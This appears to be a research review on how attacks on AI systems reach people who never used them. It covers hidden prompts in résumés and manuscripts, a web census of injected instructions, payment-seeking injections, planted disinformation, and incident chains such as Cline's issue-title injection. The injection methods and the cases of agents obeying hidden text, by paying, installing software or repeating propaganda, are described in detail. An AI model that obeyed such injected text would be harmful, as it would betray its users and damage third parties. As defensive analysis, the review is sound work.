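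However, more than 90% of the injections in real résumés contained no instruction. They were mostly hidden lists of skills or invented experience, which might fool a simple keyword search as easily as a language model. The study counts attempts and does not show whether any of these applicants got a job. Baxi and colleagues also tested only two models, both older than today's best, so the gains may be larger or smaller with the systems employers now use.

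### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them. Most forbid reviewers to submit AI-written reviews, but some reviewers do it anyway, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) points out. An author who suspects this can hide an instruction in the paper telling the AI to review it favorably. If the paper then takes one of a conference's limited places, another author, who may never have used AI, loses that place.

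*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (July 2025) lists 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv that contained hidden prompts. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined strengths for the review to praise.

It is unclear whether these prompts would have worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found that the model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses. The model's review was positive with or without the hidden text. However, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* used real review data, compared the results with human reviews, and reports a high risk of manipulation.

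AI reviewers' generous scoring makes it hard to measure how much hidden instructions help. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers took papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected, added instructions to be positive in tiny white text, and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. Even without the instructions, the papers scored above the borderline for acceptance. Their authors may have improved them after the rejection, as the researchers suggest, or the systems may be lenient. Either way, the instructions had little room to raise the scores. One system also cut off the ends of long papers, so the researchers inserted the text directly to make sure the model received it. Without that step, the model might never have received an author's hidden prompt.

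### Whether human reviewers notice

Many organisations rely on a person to check the AI system's output. Hidden text makes this check harder because attackers design it to be invisible to people. A recruiter who opens a résumé containing such text sees an ordinary document and a high score.

People caught the hidden prompts in the 18 manuscripts by finding the text itself after the authors had posted the papers. That does not show that a reviewer would have noticed anything odd about the resulting review. Software can make hidden text easier to find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a detector that compares an image of each page with the text extracted from the file and flags words that only a computer would read. hireEZ now uses it along with a second detector that looks for clues such as tiny type.

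People often follow an AI system's recommendations when nothing looks suspicious. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with help from an AI system that favoured one race. They picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. The experimenters built the bias in deliberately, without an attack, but a recruiter using an attacked system would see much the same kind of recommendation, with no obvious fault.

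Experience does not necessarily help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which the more experienced recruiters performed worse than the inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI system. In another study it cites, recruiters trusted advice from human experts more than advice from AI, so recruiters do not always defer to AI. An attack could do the most harm when the system is nearly always right, because its users have the least reason to check it.

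Employers can't solve this by telling recruiters to overrule the system more often. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to end up with worse employees. The paper concludes that a human check is weak evidence of safety unless the reviewer has the time, authority and information to correct the system. When a résumé has been manipulated, the only information the reviewer lacks is often the hidden text.

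The reviewer also has to see the right applications. In the example of the ten applicants, a recruiter who reads only the top three résumés finds that all three applicants meet the job's requirements. The honest applicant is fourth, so the recruiter never sees her résumé, however careful they are. Baxi and colleagues recommend human review of borderline cases, which would include her if the employer also looked just below the cut-off.

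## Measurements of attacks on the open web and in public chatbots

Experiments on people can't measure how often attackers plant such text, because the researchers do the manipulating themselves. To find out, other researchers have searched copies of the public web for hidden instructions or asked public chatbots about false stories that governments have spread.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

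For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers started with 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and searched each page for all of them in a single pass. Running a machine-learning detector on every page would have cost far too much.

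The same phrases appear in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked whether each match was an order to a machine or only quoted one. They judged matches with the same wording and position as a group, opened sample pages in a browser, and went through the remaining cases one at a time. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, or 43%.

They made an exception for HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends ahead of a page, and counted every match there as genuine because such phrases have no ordinary use in a header. This assumption is reasonable, but about half of the confirmed injections depend on it.

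The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These services returned only pages that matched the phrases, so the results add examples but can't help estimate how common injections are.

Most of the injections are copies of one another. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the total. The most common template, an instruction for a model to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times.

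About 70% of the injections are in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments in the code and data meant for search engines. Another 4,608 are in ordinary page elements, but only 236 were visible when the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026. Site owners had hidden most of the others, for example with white text on a white background, and about a third had disappeared since October.

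Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The search misses instructions in images, in most languages other than English, in disguised wording and on pages behind a login. It also misses sites that show an injection only to AI visitors, and it would miss text without a command, such as the false refund rule in the marketplace test. Most of the search phrases were likely to find injections that try to replace the model's task, so the finding that 99% of the injections do this is little evidence of how attackers in general behave.

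### What the injections are for

Two researchers grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group with one or more aims, so the rows of this table add up to more than 15,387:

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
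| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive looks like self-defence. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,840 have injections that try to make a model produce garbage and 1,795 have injections that protect data, so at least 1,593 have both. A site owner who forbids AI systems to reuse personal information and also tells them to return random numbers is probably trying to disrupt scrapers, which are programs that copy content from websites.

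The 1,521 promotional injections matter more to non-users. They include 1,040 that praise a product or page, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that promote a job candidate. The study has no category for attacks on a competitor's reputation, although promoting one business can take sales from another.

Searches of the public web also miss many injections. Common Crawl yielded 48 for job candidates, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found roughly 2,000 résumés with hidden injections at a single recruitment company. Common Crawl contains few résumés because people send them to employers and recruiters rather than publish them. It also contains few private emails or company documents, which are the main way to get an injection into an office assistant.

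Google searched the same archive for certain phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the results and had people check them. It found jokes, guidance for AI summaries, promotion and attempts to keep AI visitors away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Detections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could come from a small number of sites.

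### How often models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 web pages, each containing a different injection. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
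| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The rate was highest for small models reading plain text, at 8.0%. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that somebody hid part of it, so the injection looks like any other sentence. The other formats keep some of those signs.

However, the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because these formats are long, and some models failed when the page exceeded the amount of text they could process. The snapshot is a fairer comparison with plain text because models rarely failed on it.

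The averages may also understate how often injections in the page itself work. Of the four formats, only the full response includes headers, so in the other three the models presumably never received the injections that site owners had placed in headers. Many real agents don't receive headers either, so those injections may be harmless to them.

Across all formats, models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. Unlike the injections in the hacking competition, these weren't adapted to the models or the task. Summarizing is also a mild test because it doesn't show whether an agent would send a message or spend money.

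### Eight pages in a million

The Common Crawl sample contained injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about 11 per million. A few hosts can change the page rate a lot. For example, one template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

If AI systems opened a billion of these pages at random, about 8,000 would contain an injection. If models followed 1.1% of those injections, as in the snapshot trials, about 90 would succeed. Most of those would produce random numbers or other nonsense, which the user would probably notice.

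But an AI agent that needs a supplier or a piece of software follows search results rather than choosing pages at random, and an attacker can write a page to rank highly for that search. Injections were generally rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but even among popular sites, rates were higher for job listings, shopping and web hosting. An agent using these sites might well make a decision that affects somebody else.

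A single page can also do a lot of damage, as in the building society example, and injections stay online long enough for AI systems to read them. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy already contained an injection a year before the October snapshot.

The average also misleads in the other direction, because most of the 9,676 pages pose no threat to anyone outside the AI system. A web census can show what people have planted, but the risk also depends on which agents read it and what those agents can do.

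### Injections that ask for money

In 2026, several security companies reported prompt injections that try to make AI agents send payments. Each company sells products that it says protect against such attacks, and advertises them in its report. This gives the companies a reason to stress the danger, but they also see web traffic that outside researchers can't.

*Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers injections that seek unauthorised payments and one on a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount. Hidden text on that page tells any AI system that checks advertisements to approve this one. If this worked, it would mainly hurt shoppers who see the advertisement, most of whom would never have used the checking system. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this has worked against a system in use. It has little information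 about which attacks succeed, so its severity labels, such as "high severity", reflect what the attacker wants.

The security company Forcepoint published a similar collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One injection includes a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the transfer. Another is meant to steer agents to a donation link. Others are much less alarming, such as instructions to write a poem about corn or add the word "cows" to summaries. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but documents no payment, victim or loss.

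The most detailed report is *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by Zscaler, another security company. Zscaler found a website posing as the documentation for a piece of software. Hidden text on the site tells agents that fixing an error requires a $3 licence, which they can buy with a card or cryptocurrency. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the software would find it.

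Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The test ran in a closed environment with no real money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that they may come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount would not have proved that an agent made it, because human visitors see the same payment options.

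Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, that contained hidden text instructing AI models to treat it as the official site. No model accepted the fake as official when it was also given the real site. One model accepted it when given the fake and other sources but not the real site, and a different model accepted it when given only the fake.

Zscaler documented two real attempts and several successes in a test. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless records the same report as an incident "resulting in financial losses" and lists the harm as having already happened. An AI system wrote the text of the entry, which is part of an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Counts of losses based on such entries will include some attempts.

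### Falsehoods planted for chatbots to repeat

An attacker can also influence a chatbot without giving it any instructions, by publishing false stories online. The stories might end up in a model's training data, which would be a form of data poisoning, or the chatbot might retrieve them when it searches the web for an answer. The second route is much easier, because the stories don't have to survive data cleaning and later training.

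The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). That figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories and rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It argued that the network's main purpose was to influence chatbots, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

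Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

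They blame data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find little except propaganda. All 34 references to Pravda sites came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, rather than to broad questions about claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

This is a good reason to doubt that Russia had corrupted the models themselves. It is less reassuring about planted stories, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event that reliable news outlets have had no reason to cover. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes false corruption stories about purchases of specific luxury properties, including a hotel and casino in Cyprus. When questions included the names of such properties, several chatbots found Russian propaganda sites and repeated their claims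 as fact.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. They also found that, of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site but didn't support the false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and a third of them presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

Planted stories can reach people who never use a chatbot. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), Wikipedia contributors regularly used Pravda sites as sources. Readers of articles that cite these sites get the claims from Wikipedia, and a chatbot may later get them there too. The corruption stories had already reached members of the US Congress through social media. When a falsehood spreads by several routes, it is hard to say how much of its effect a chatbot caused.

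### The newest tests

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They chose 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected that premise.

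Overall, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with ordinary search results, which is useful because somebody without a chatbot would probably have used a search engine. Chatbots left the falsehood completely unchallenged less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories, while Google's debunked most of them.

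A page of search results passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, even if a reader would have clicked on one that did. Because this standard was generous to search engines, the chatbots' advantage may be larger than the comparison shows.

Some answers were partly right. Meta AI treated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a genuine magazine story and did not say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have learned only the falsehood. NPR counted mixed answers like this as failures to debunk.

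*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an August audit for NewsGuard, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the difference came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't spread the falsehood, so the 53% is not the rate at which the Chinese chatbots repeated falsehoods.

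Western chatbots used planted sources in some cases. When NewsGuard asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president, Copilot cited an article from a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. When NPR asked ChatGPT a similar question, it warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

### Why the rates differ so much

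The published rates for planted or state-backed content run from 5% to 57%. They come from tests that asked different questions and counted different things:

| Test | Questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network's false claims | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 on Kremlin-linked claims, mostly very specific | Supported the claim | 5% |
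| Foundation for Defense of Democracies, March 2026 | Global conflicts | Cited state-aligned media | 57% |
| NPR | 30 on recent false stories | Did not fully debunk the story | About 25% |
| Lin and Blachez, Western chatbots | Pro-China false claims | Did not debunk the claim | 24% |

The highest figure, reported in AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026), comes from a US think tank. It counts answers that cite a state-aligned source, but an answer can cite one to reject it or to report what a government said.

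The choice of questions strongly affects the result, even within one study. Ten of Alyukov and colleagues' 13 questions were very specific, and 34 of the 320 answers to them (11%) referred to a Pravda site. None of the 96 answers to the three broad questions did, which brought the overall rate down to 8%. If only one question in a hundred had been that specific, the rate for the same chatbots would have been about 0.1%.

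NewsGuard is looking for weaknesses, so it asks about falsehoods it knows are circulating. Its rates are useful for comparing chatbots or finding faults to fix, but they don't describe the answers people normally get. Google objected to NPR's test for the same reason, calling the questions "rare". The language of the question also matters, and NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English.

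The choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%, because Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's own questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation, and for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules. Timing may have contributed too. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that had gone wrong, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. If companies made similar repairs after NewsGuard's March report, a test in April would have found fewer failures.

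None of these tests measures how many people ask such questions. The AI companies could find out from their own records, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish totals. It would also help to know what people believed before they asked. Someone who asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery has probably already accepted the false story. If the chatbot doesn't reject the premise, that person is no better informed, but if it does, as all six did, it may correct a false belief they picked up elsewhere.

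## Incidents traced from the attack to its victims

A web search can find planted text but can't show whether it harmed anyone. After an incident, investigators can sometimes trace an attack all the way to its victims, using release histories, computer logs and the accounts of the people involved. One of the best-documented attacks involved Cline, a coding tool, and probably began with a prompt injection.

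### An agent that sorted bug reports

Cline is an open-source AI assistant for programmers that runs in a code editor or from the command line. Its developers work on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an automated job in which Anthropic's model Claude analysed each new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the temporary computer it was using.

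The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. Khan's *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains that the job copied each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could put an instruction in the title. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and in every attempt Claude installed software that Khan had chosen.

The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted all but 0.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's hacking competition. The two results are hard to compare because Khan doesn't report how many attempts the test involved. Khan's attack was probably easier, though, because installing software is routine work for a coding agent and because Khan, unlike most attackers in the competition, didn't have to deceive a user.

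### From the sorting agent to the publishing keys

The sorting job had permission to read Cline's code and reply to issues, but not to change the code or publish a new version. However, GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a store of temporary files, called a cache, and the job that released Cline's nightly test versions loaded files from that cache to save time. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could replace some of those files with tampered ones and wait for the release job to load them at about 2 a.m. UTC.

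The release job held Cline's publishing tokens, which software stores accept as proof that an update comes from the right company. The job published only test versions, but its tokens also worked for the main product. The two stores that carry Cline's extension for the code editor VS Code tie a token to a publisher, not to a single product. On npm, a public library of software packages, Cline used the same package for the test and finished versions of its command-line tool.

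So anyone with a free GitHub account could, in principle, gain the ability to send an update to every Cline user by writing one issue title.

### A warning that nobody answered

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February, and received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes.

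By then somebody else had probably broken in. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly release job had failed several times in an unusual way. Khan recognised the pattern because it matched the traces left by a tool Khan had written and published to demonstrate this kind of attack. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working keys for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on to Cline.

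Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing keys, that the old ones no longer worked and that users didn't need to do anything. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. The npm management page they used to check their work showed no active keys because it didn't list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report from StepSecurity, a company whose software monitors npm for suspicious releases and flagged this one after 14 minutes. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., nearly eight hours after the unauthorised one, so most downloads of version 2.3.0 probably came after it was flagged.

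### What the release did, and to whom

Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous one and found one added line, which installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline reports that nobody accessed its users' data. An entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, is still titled "Malicious code in cline" (OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026)). The two descriptions are compatible because the added program was harmless in itself, but the developers who received it had not agreed to install it.

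Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. It also quotes Microsoft's security researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The download figure is about normal for the package, which had around 90,000 downloads a week, or 4,300 every eight hours. It doesn't show how many people were affected, because one developer or a company's automated systems may download a package several times.

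These developers used Cline but not the agent that sorted its bug reports, which was probably the component that failed. Many of them wouldn't have known the agent existed. If the attacker had added a program that stole passwords, the next victims would have been the developers' employers and their customers, most of whom had never heard of Cline.

The damage stayed small partly because Cline had properly replaced the keys for its VS Code extension, which had a far larger audience (the company had recently celebrated 5 million installs). Only the attacker's choice of a harmless program protected the people who did receive version 2.3.0.

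### Where the chain could have broken

Not every link in this chain is equally certain, and a different change would have broken each one:

| Link | Evidence | A change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent run a stranger's commands | Khan did this on a copy; nobody has shown that the real attacker did | Don't let the agent run commands |
| Tampered files pass from the sorting job to the release job | Inferred from the unusual failures | Stop release jobs from loading shared files |
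| The attacker gets a key to the main product | Somebody later used the key; how they got it is an inference | Give the nightly job a separate package and a key that works only for that package |
| The flaw stays open for over five weeks | Confirmed by Cline | Have somebody read security reports and act on them |
| The exposed key stays active | Confirmed by Cline | Test that the old key no longer works |
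| The key is enough to publish a release | Confirmed by Cline | Accept releases only from Cline's own build system |
| Developers install the release | Download count | Stay on a known version until others have checked the new one |

Khan says it is "unclear" how the real attacker got in, but calls the sorting agent "the most obvious path". In its post-mortem, Cline explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title and then describes the use of the key, but does not state that the attacker took this route.

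Only the first change in the table concerns the AI system. The others are ordinary security measures, and Cline has since adopted several of them. It removed the sorting agent, stopped using shared files in jobs that hold publishing keys, and gave up long-lived npm keys. Khan and Cline agree that none of the techniques was new. The agent gave attackers an easy way in, because previously they would have had to contribute code or take over a developer's account.

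The same weakness can exist in much larger projects. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described a similar path from the agent that labelled issues for OpenAI's coding tool Codex towards the tool's published releases.

### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in public replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours.

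xAI explained that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's standing instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This was not a prompt injection. The text arrived through the channel that developers use to control the model, and the model followed it, as it should. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions would therefore not have helped. The company had lost controllability because somebody could change the instructions without its approval.

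xAI already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got round it. The company promised new checks to stop its employees from editing the instructions without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. This suggests that the person worked there, although the statement didn't identify anyone. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. Outsiders can't check either explanation, because only xAI has the records of who changed what. They can at least check later versions of the instructions, which xAI began to publish on GitHub, according to IT-Online.

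The non-users here are people on X who saw the replies without having asked Grok anything. The replies were public, but there is no count of how many people read them and no measurement of what they believed afterwards. The effect on opinion was probably small, as it was in Velez and colleagues' experiment, even though the chatbot there waited for natural openings and Grok did not. Grok's remarks appeared under questions about baseball, so people noticed them the same day. An attacker who changed only the answers to questions about South Africa might have gone undetected for much longer.

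### Stolen keys from a sales chatbot

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It needs access to other systems, such as the customer records that many companies keep with the software firm Salesforce. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave access to those records without a password.

An attacker obtained these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the investigation by Google's security teams. The attacker looked up support cases, sales accounts and lists of users, then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google reported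 that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email from a very small number of accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The people at risk included those organisations' employees and customers. The attacker could have found a password that a customer had once included in a support request, even if that customer had never used the chatbot or visited a page that offered it.

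Larsen and colleagues trace the theft to the tokens, as does Foulger (2026) in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, a review for the security company Darktrace almost a year later. Neither account describes any manipulation of Drift's model, and the chatbot could have answered every visitor correctly throughout those ten days. The same theft could have happened through a calendar or mailing-list tool with the same access, so the incident is weak evidence about the dangers of language models, but it shows how much data a company can expose by connecting a chatbot to its records.

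The investigation also doesn't establish who was ultimately harmed. The 700 organisations were "potentially affected", so some may have had nothing stolen, and between them they could have thousands or millions of customers. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted passwords and keys for further break-ins, but they don't trace any later break-in to a particular stolen password.

### Instagram's recovery assistant

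A case from spring 2026 involved an AI system's actions more directly. Meta had given Instagram an AI assistant to help people who were locked out of their accounts. Attackers found that they could name someone else's account, ask the assistant to use a new email address, and receive a password reset link or code there.

According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, the attackers briefly took over the accounts of the Obama White House and of a senior member of the US Space Force and posted pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have seized short account names, whose resale value they put at more than half a million dollars.

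Most of the victims were less prominent. Meta notified 20,225 people, according to a Maine filing described in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. The intruders could have seen dates of birth, contact details and private messages, though Meta doesn't know what they looked at. The victims used Instagram, but they could lose their accounts without using the recovery assistant. The private messages also belonged partly to the people who had written to the victims.

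The newsletter gives the figure as "at least" 20,225. But Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the count for that state an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the true total is probably a little below 20,225.

Meta also maintains in its letter that the assistant "functioned as intended", and blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the new email address with the one on file. Krebs on Security instead describes attackers tricking a chatbot, and quotes a researcher who compares this to deceiving a human support worker.

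The disagreement matters more for classifying the case than for preventing the next one. A model that talks to strangers will sometimes agree to a bad request, so the check on the email address has to happen in ordinary software that the conversation can't influence. This is an application of David C's rule that a model should have no more power than the stranger it is dealing with. Account holders could also protect themselves, since the attackers said their method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message.

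### Reports from later in 2026

The case most similar to Cline's came in October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked master key that nobody had cancelled. The key was for LiteLLM, software that passes requests between a company's programs and various AI models. The attackers then published a malicious release on PyPI, a public library of Python packages.

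As at Cline, an old key that still worked led to an unauthorised release. This time the added code was harmful. It stole passwords and keys and installed a hidden way back into the computer. Anyone who installed the release could be a victim, even if they had never used the AI gateway. The attack began with a leaked key and didn't require deceiving a model, so in that respect it resembles Drift more than Cline.

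Larger losses of data came from criminals who used AI as a tool. In September, *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that one person had used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. The same month, Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first data breach carried out with an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). In both cases, the attackers appear to have abused AI systems rather than compromised them, but the cardholders were still non-users who lost data.

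Other reports describe attacks without victims. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four that research teams published within about ten days in July. In one, a browser extension could forge a click and make Anthropic's browser assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Such attacks are laboratory demonstrations, even when they involve a product that people use every day.

### How far to trust a case report

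Details of an incident can change from one account to the next. Khan did not settle how the attacker got into Cline, and the AI Incident Database qualifies its account with the word "reportedly". *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the software security company Snyk, states as fact that the attacker "exploited the same flaw". The headline of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* also treats the probable cause as certain, and it counts 4,000 downloads as 4,000 computers.

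The companies involved know the most, but they have customers to reassure and may make mistakes. Six days before the unauthorised release, Cline told Khan that all its old keys no longer worked. It corrected this only after an attacker had used one of them. Khan's independent account is valuable because it records what Cline said at each stage, including statements that turned out to be wrong.

Incidents also become known for reasons largely unrelated to how much harm they cause. Khan could watch for tampering because Cline's automated jobs ran in public. Grok's replies were also public, and Meta had to notify state authorities. None of this would help the laundry in the hotel example discover the attack, because it would receive only an ordinary cancellation.

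Known incidents are usually those in which every link in the chain held, so they can show that a chain is possible but are a poor basis for estimating how often each link holds. Security researchers had already described the mistake in Cline's sorting job as a general pattern before the attack. Other projects may have made the same mistake without anyone exploiting it, which would leave no incident to report.

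The headline figures also measure different things. The figure of 4,000 for Cline counts downloads, the 700 for Drift counts organisations, and the 20,225 for Instagram counts people whom Meta notified. The incidents therefore cannot be meaningfully ranked by these figures, none of which measures money lost.

| Attack | Lost property | Intermediate steps | Victims | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
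| Cline: probable injection into an issue-sorting agent | Integrity and controllability | Tampered files, stolen publishing key, unauthorised release | Developers who installed version 2.3.0 | Strong for the release; the way in is an inference |
| Grok: unauthorised change to its instructions | Controllability | Political claims in public replies | People on X who read them | Strong for the replies; only xAI's word for the cause; effect unmeasured |
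| Drift: stolen tokens | Confidentiality of the chatbot's connections; no known attack on the model | Copied customer records, search for passwords | Employees and customers of possibly more than 700 organisations | Strong for the theft; no count of people or later break-ins |
| Instagram: requests to a recovery assistant | Controllability, though Meta blames separate code | Password reset sent to the attacker, account takeover | Up to about 20,000 account holders, and people who had written to them | Strong for the takeovers; unknown how much data the attackers read |
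| LiteLLM: leaked master key | Confidentiality | Stolen GitHub tokens, malicious release | Anyone who installed the release | One news report; number of victims unclear |
| Card theft with AI agents | None apparent; abuse | Automated break-ins at 27 organisations | People whose details were among 600,000 card records | One news report; theft of records, not a measured loss of money |

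## Financial losses and effects on the wider economy

The economic effects of an attack can take time to appear. If an attacker makes a hotel's AI purchasing agent cancel an order with a laundry, the laundry loses income immediately, but local shops may not lose sales until the laundry lays off workers. Attacks can also spread false news that moves prices, frighten savers into withdrawing money from a bank, or cause simultaneous errors at many companies that rely on the same model.

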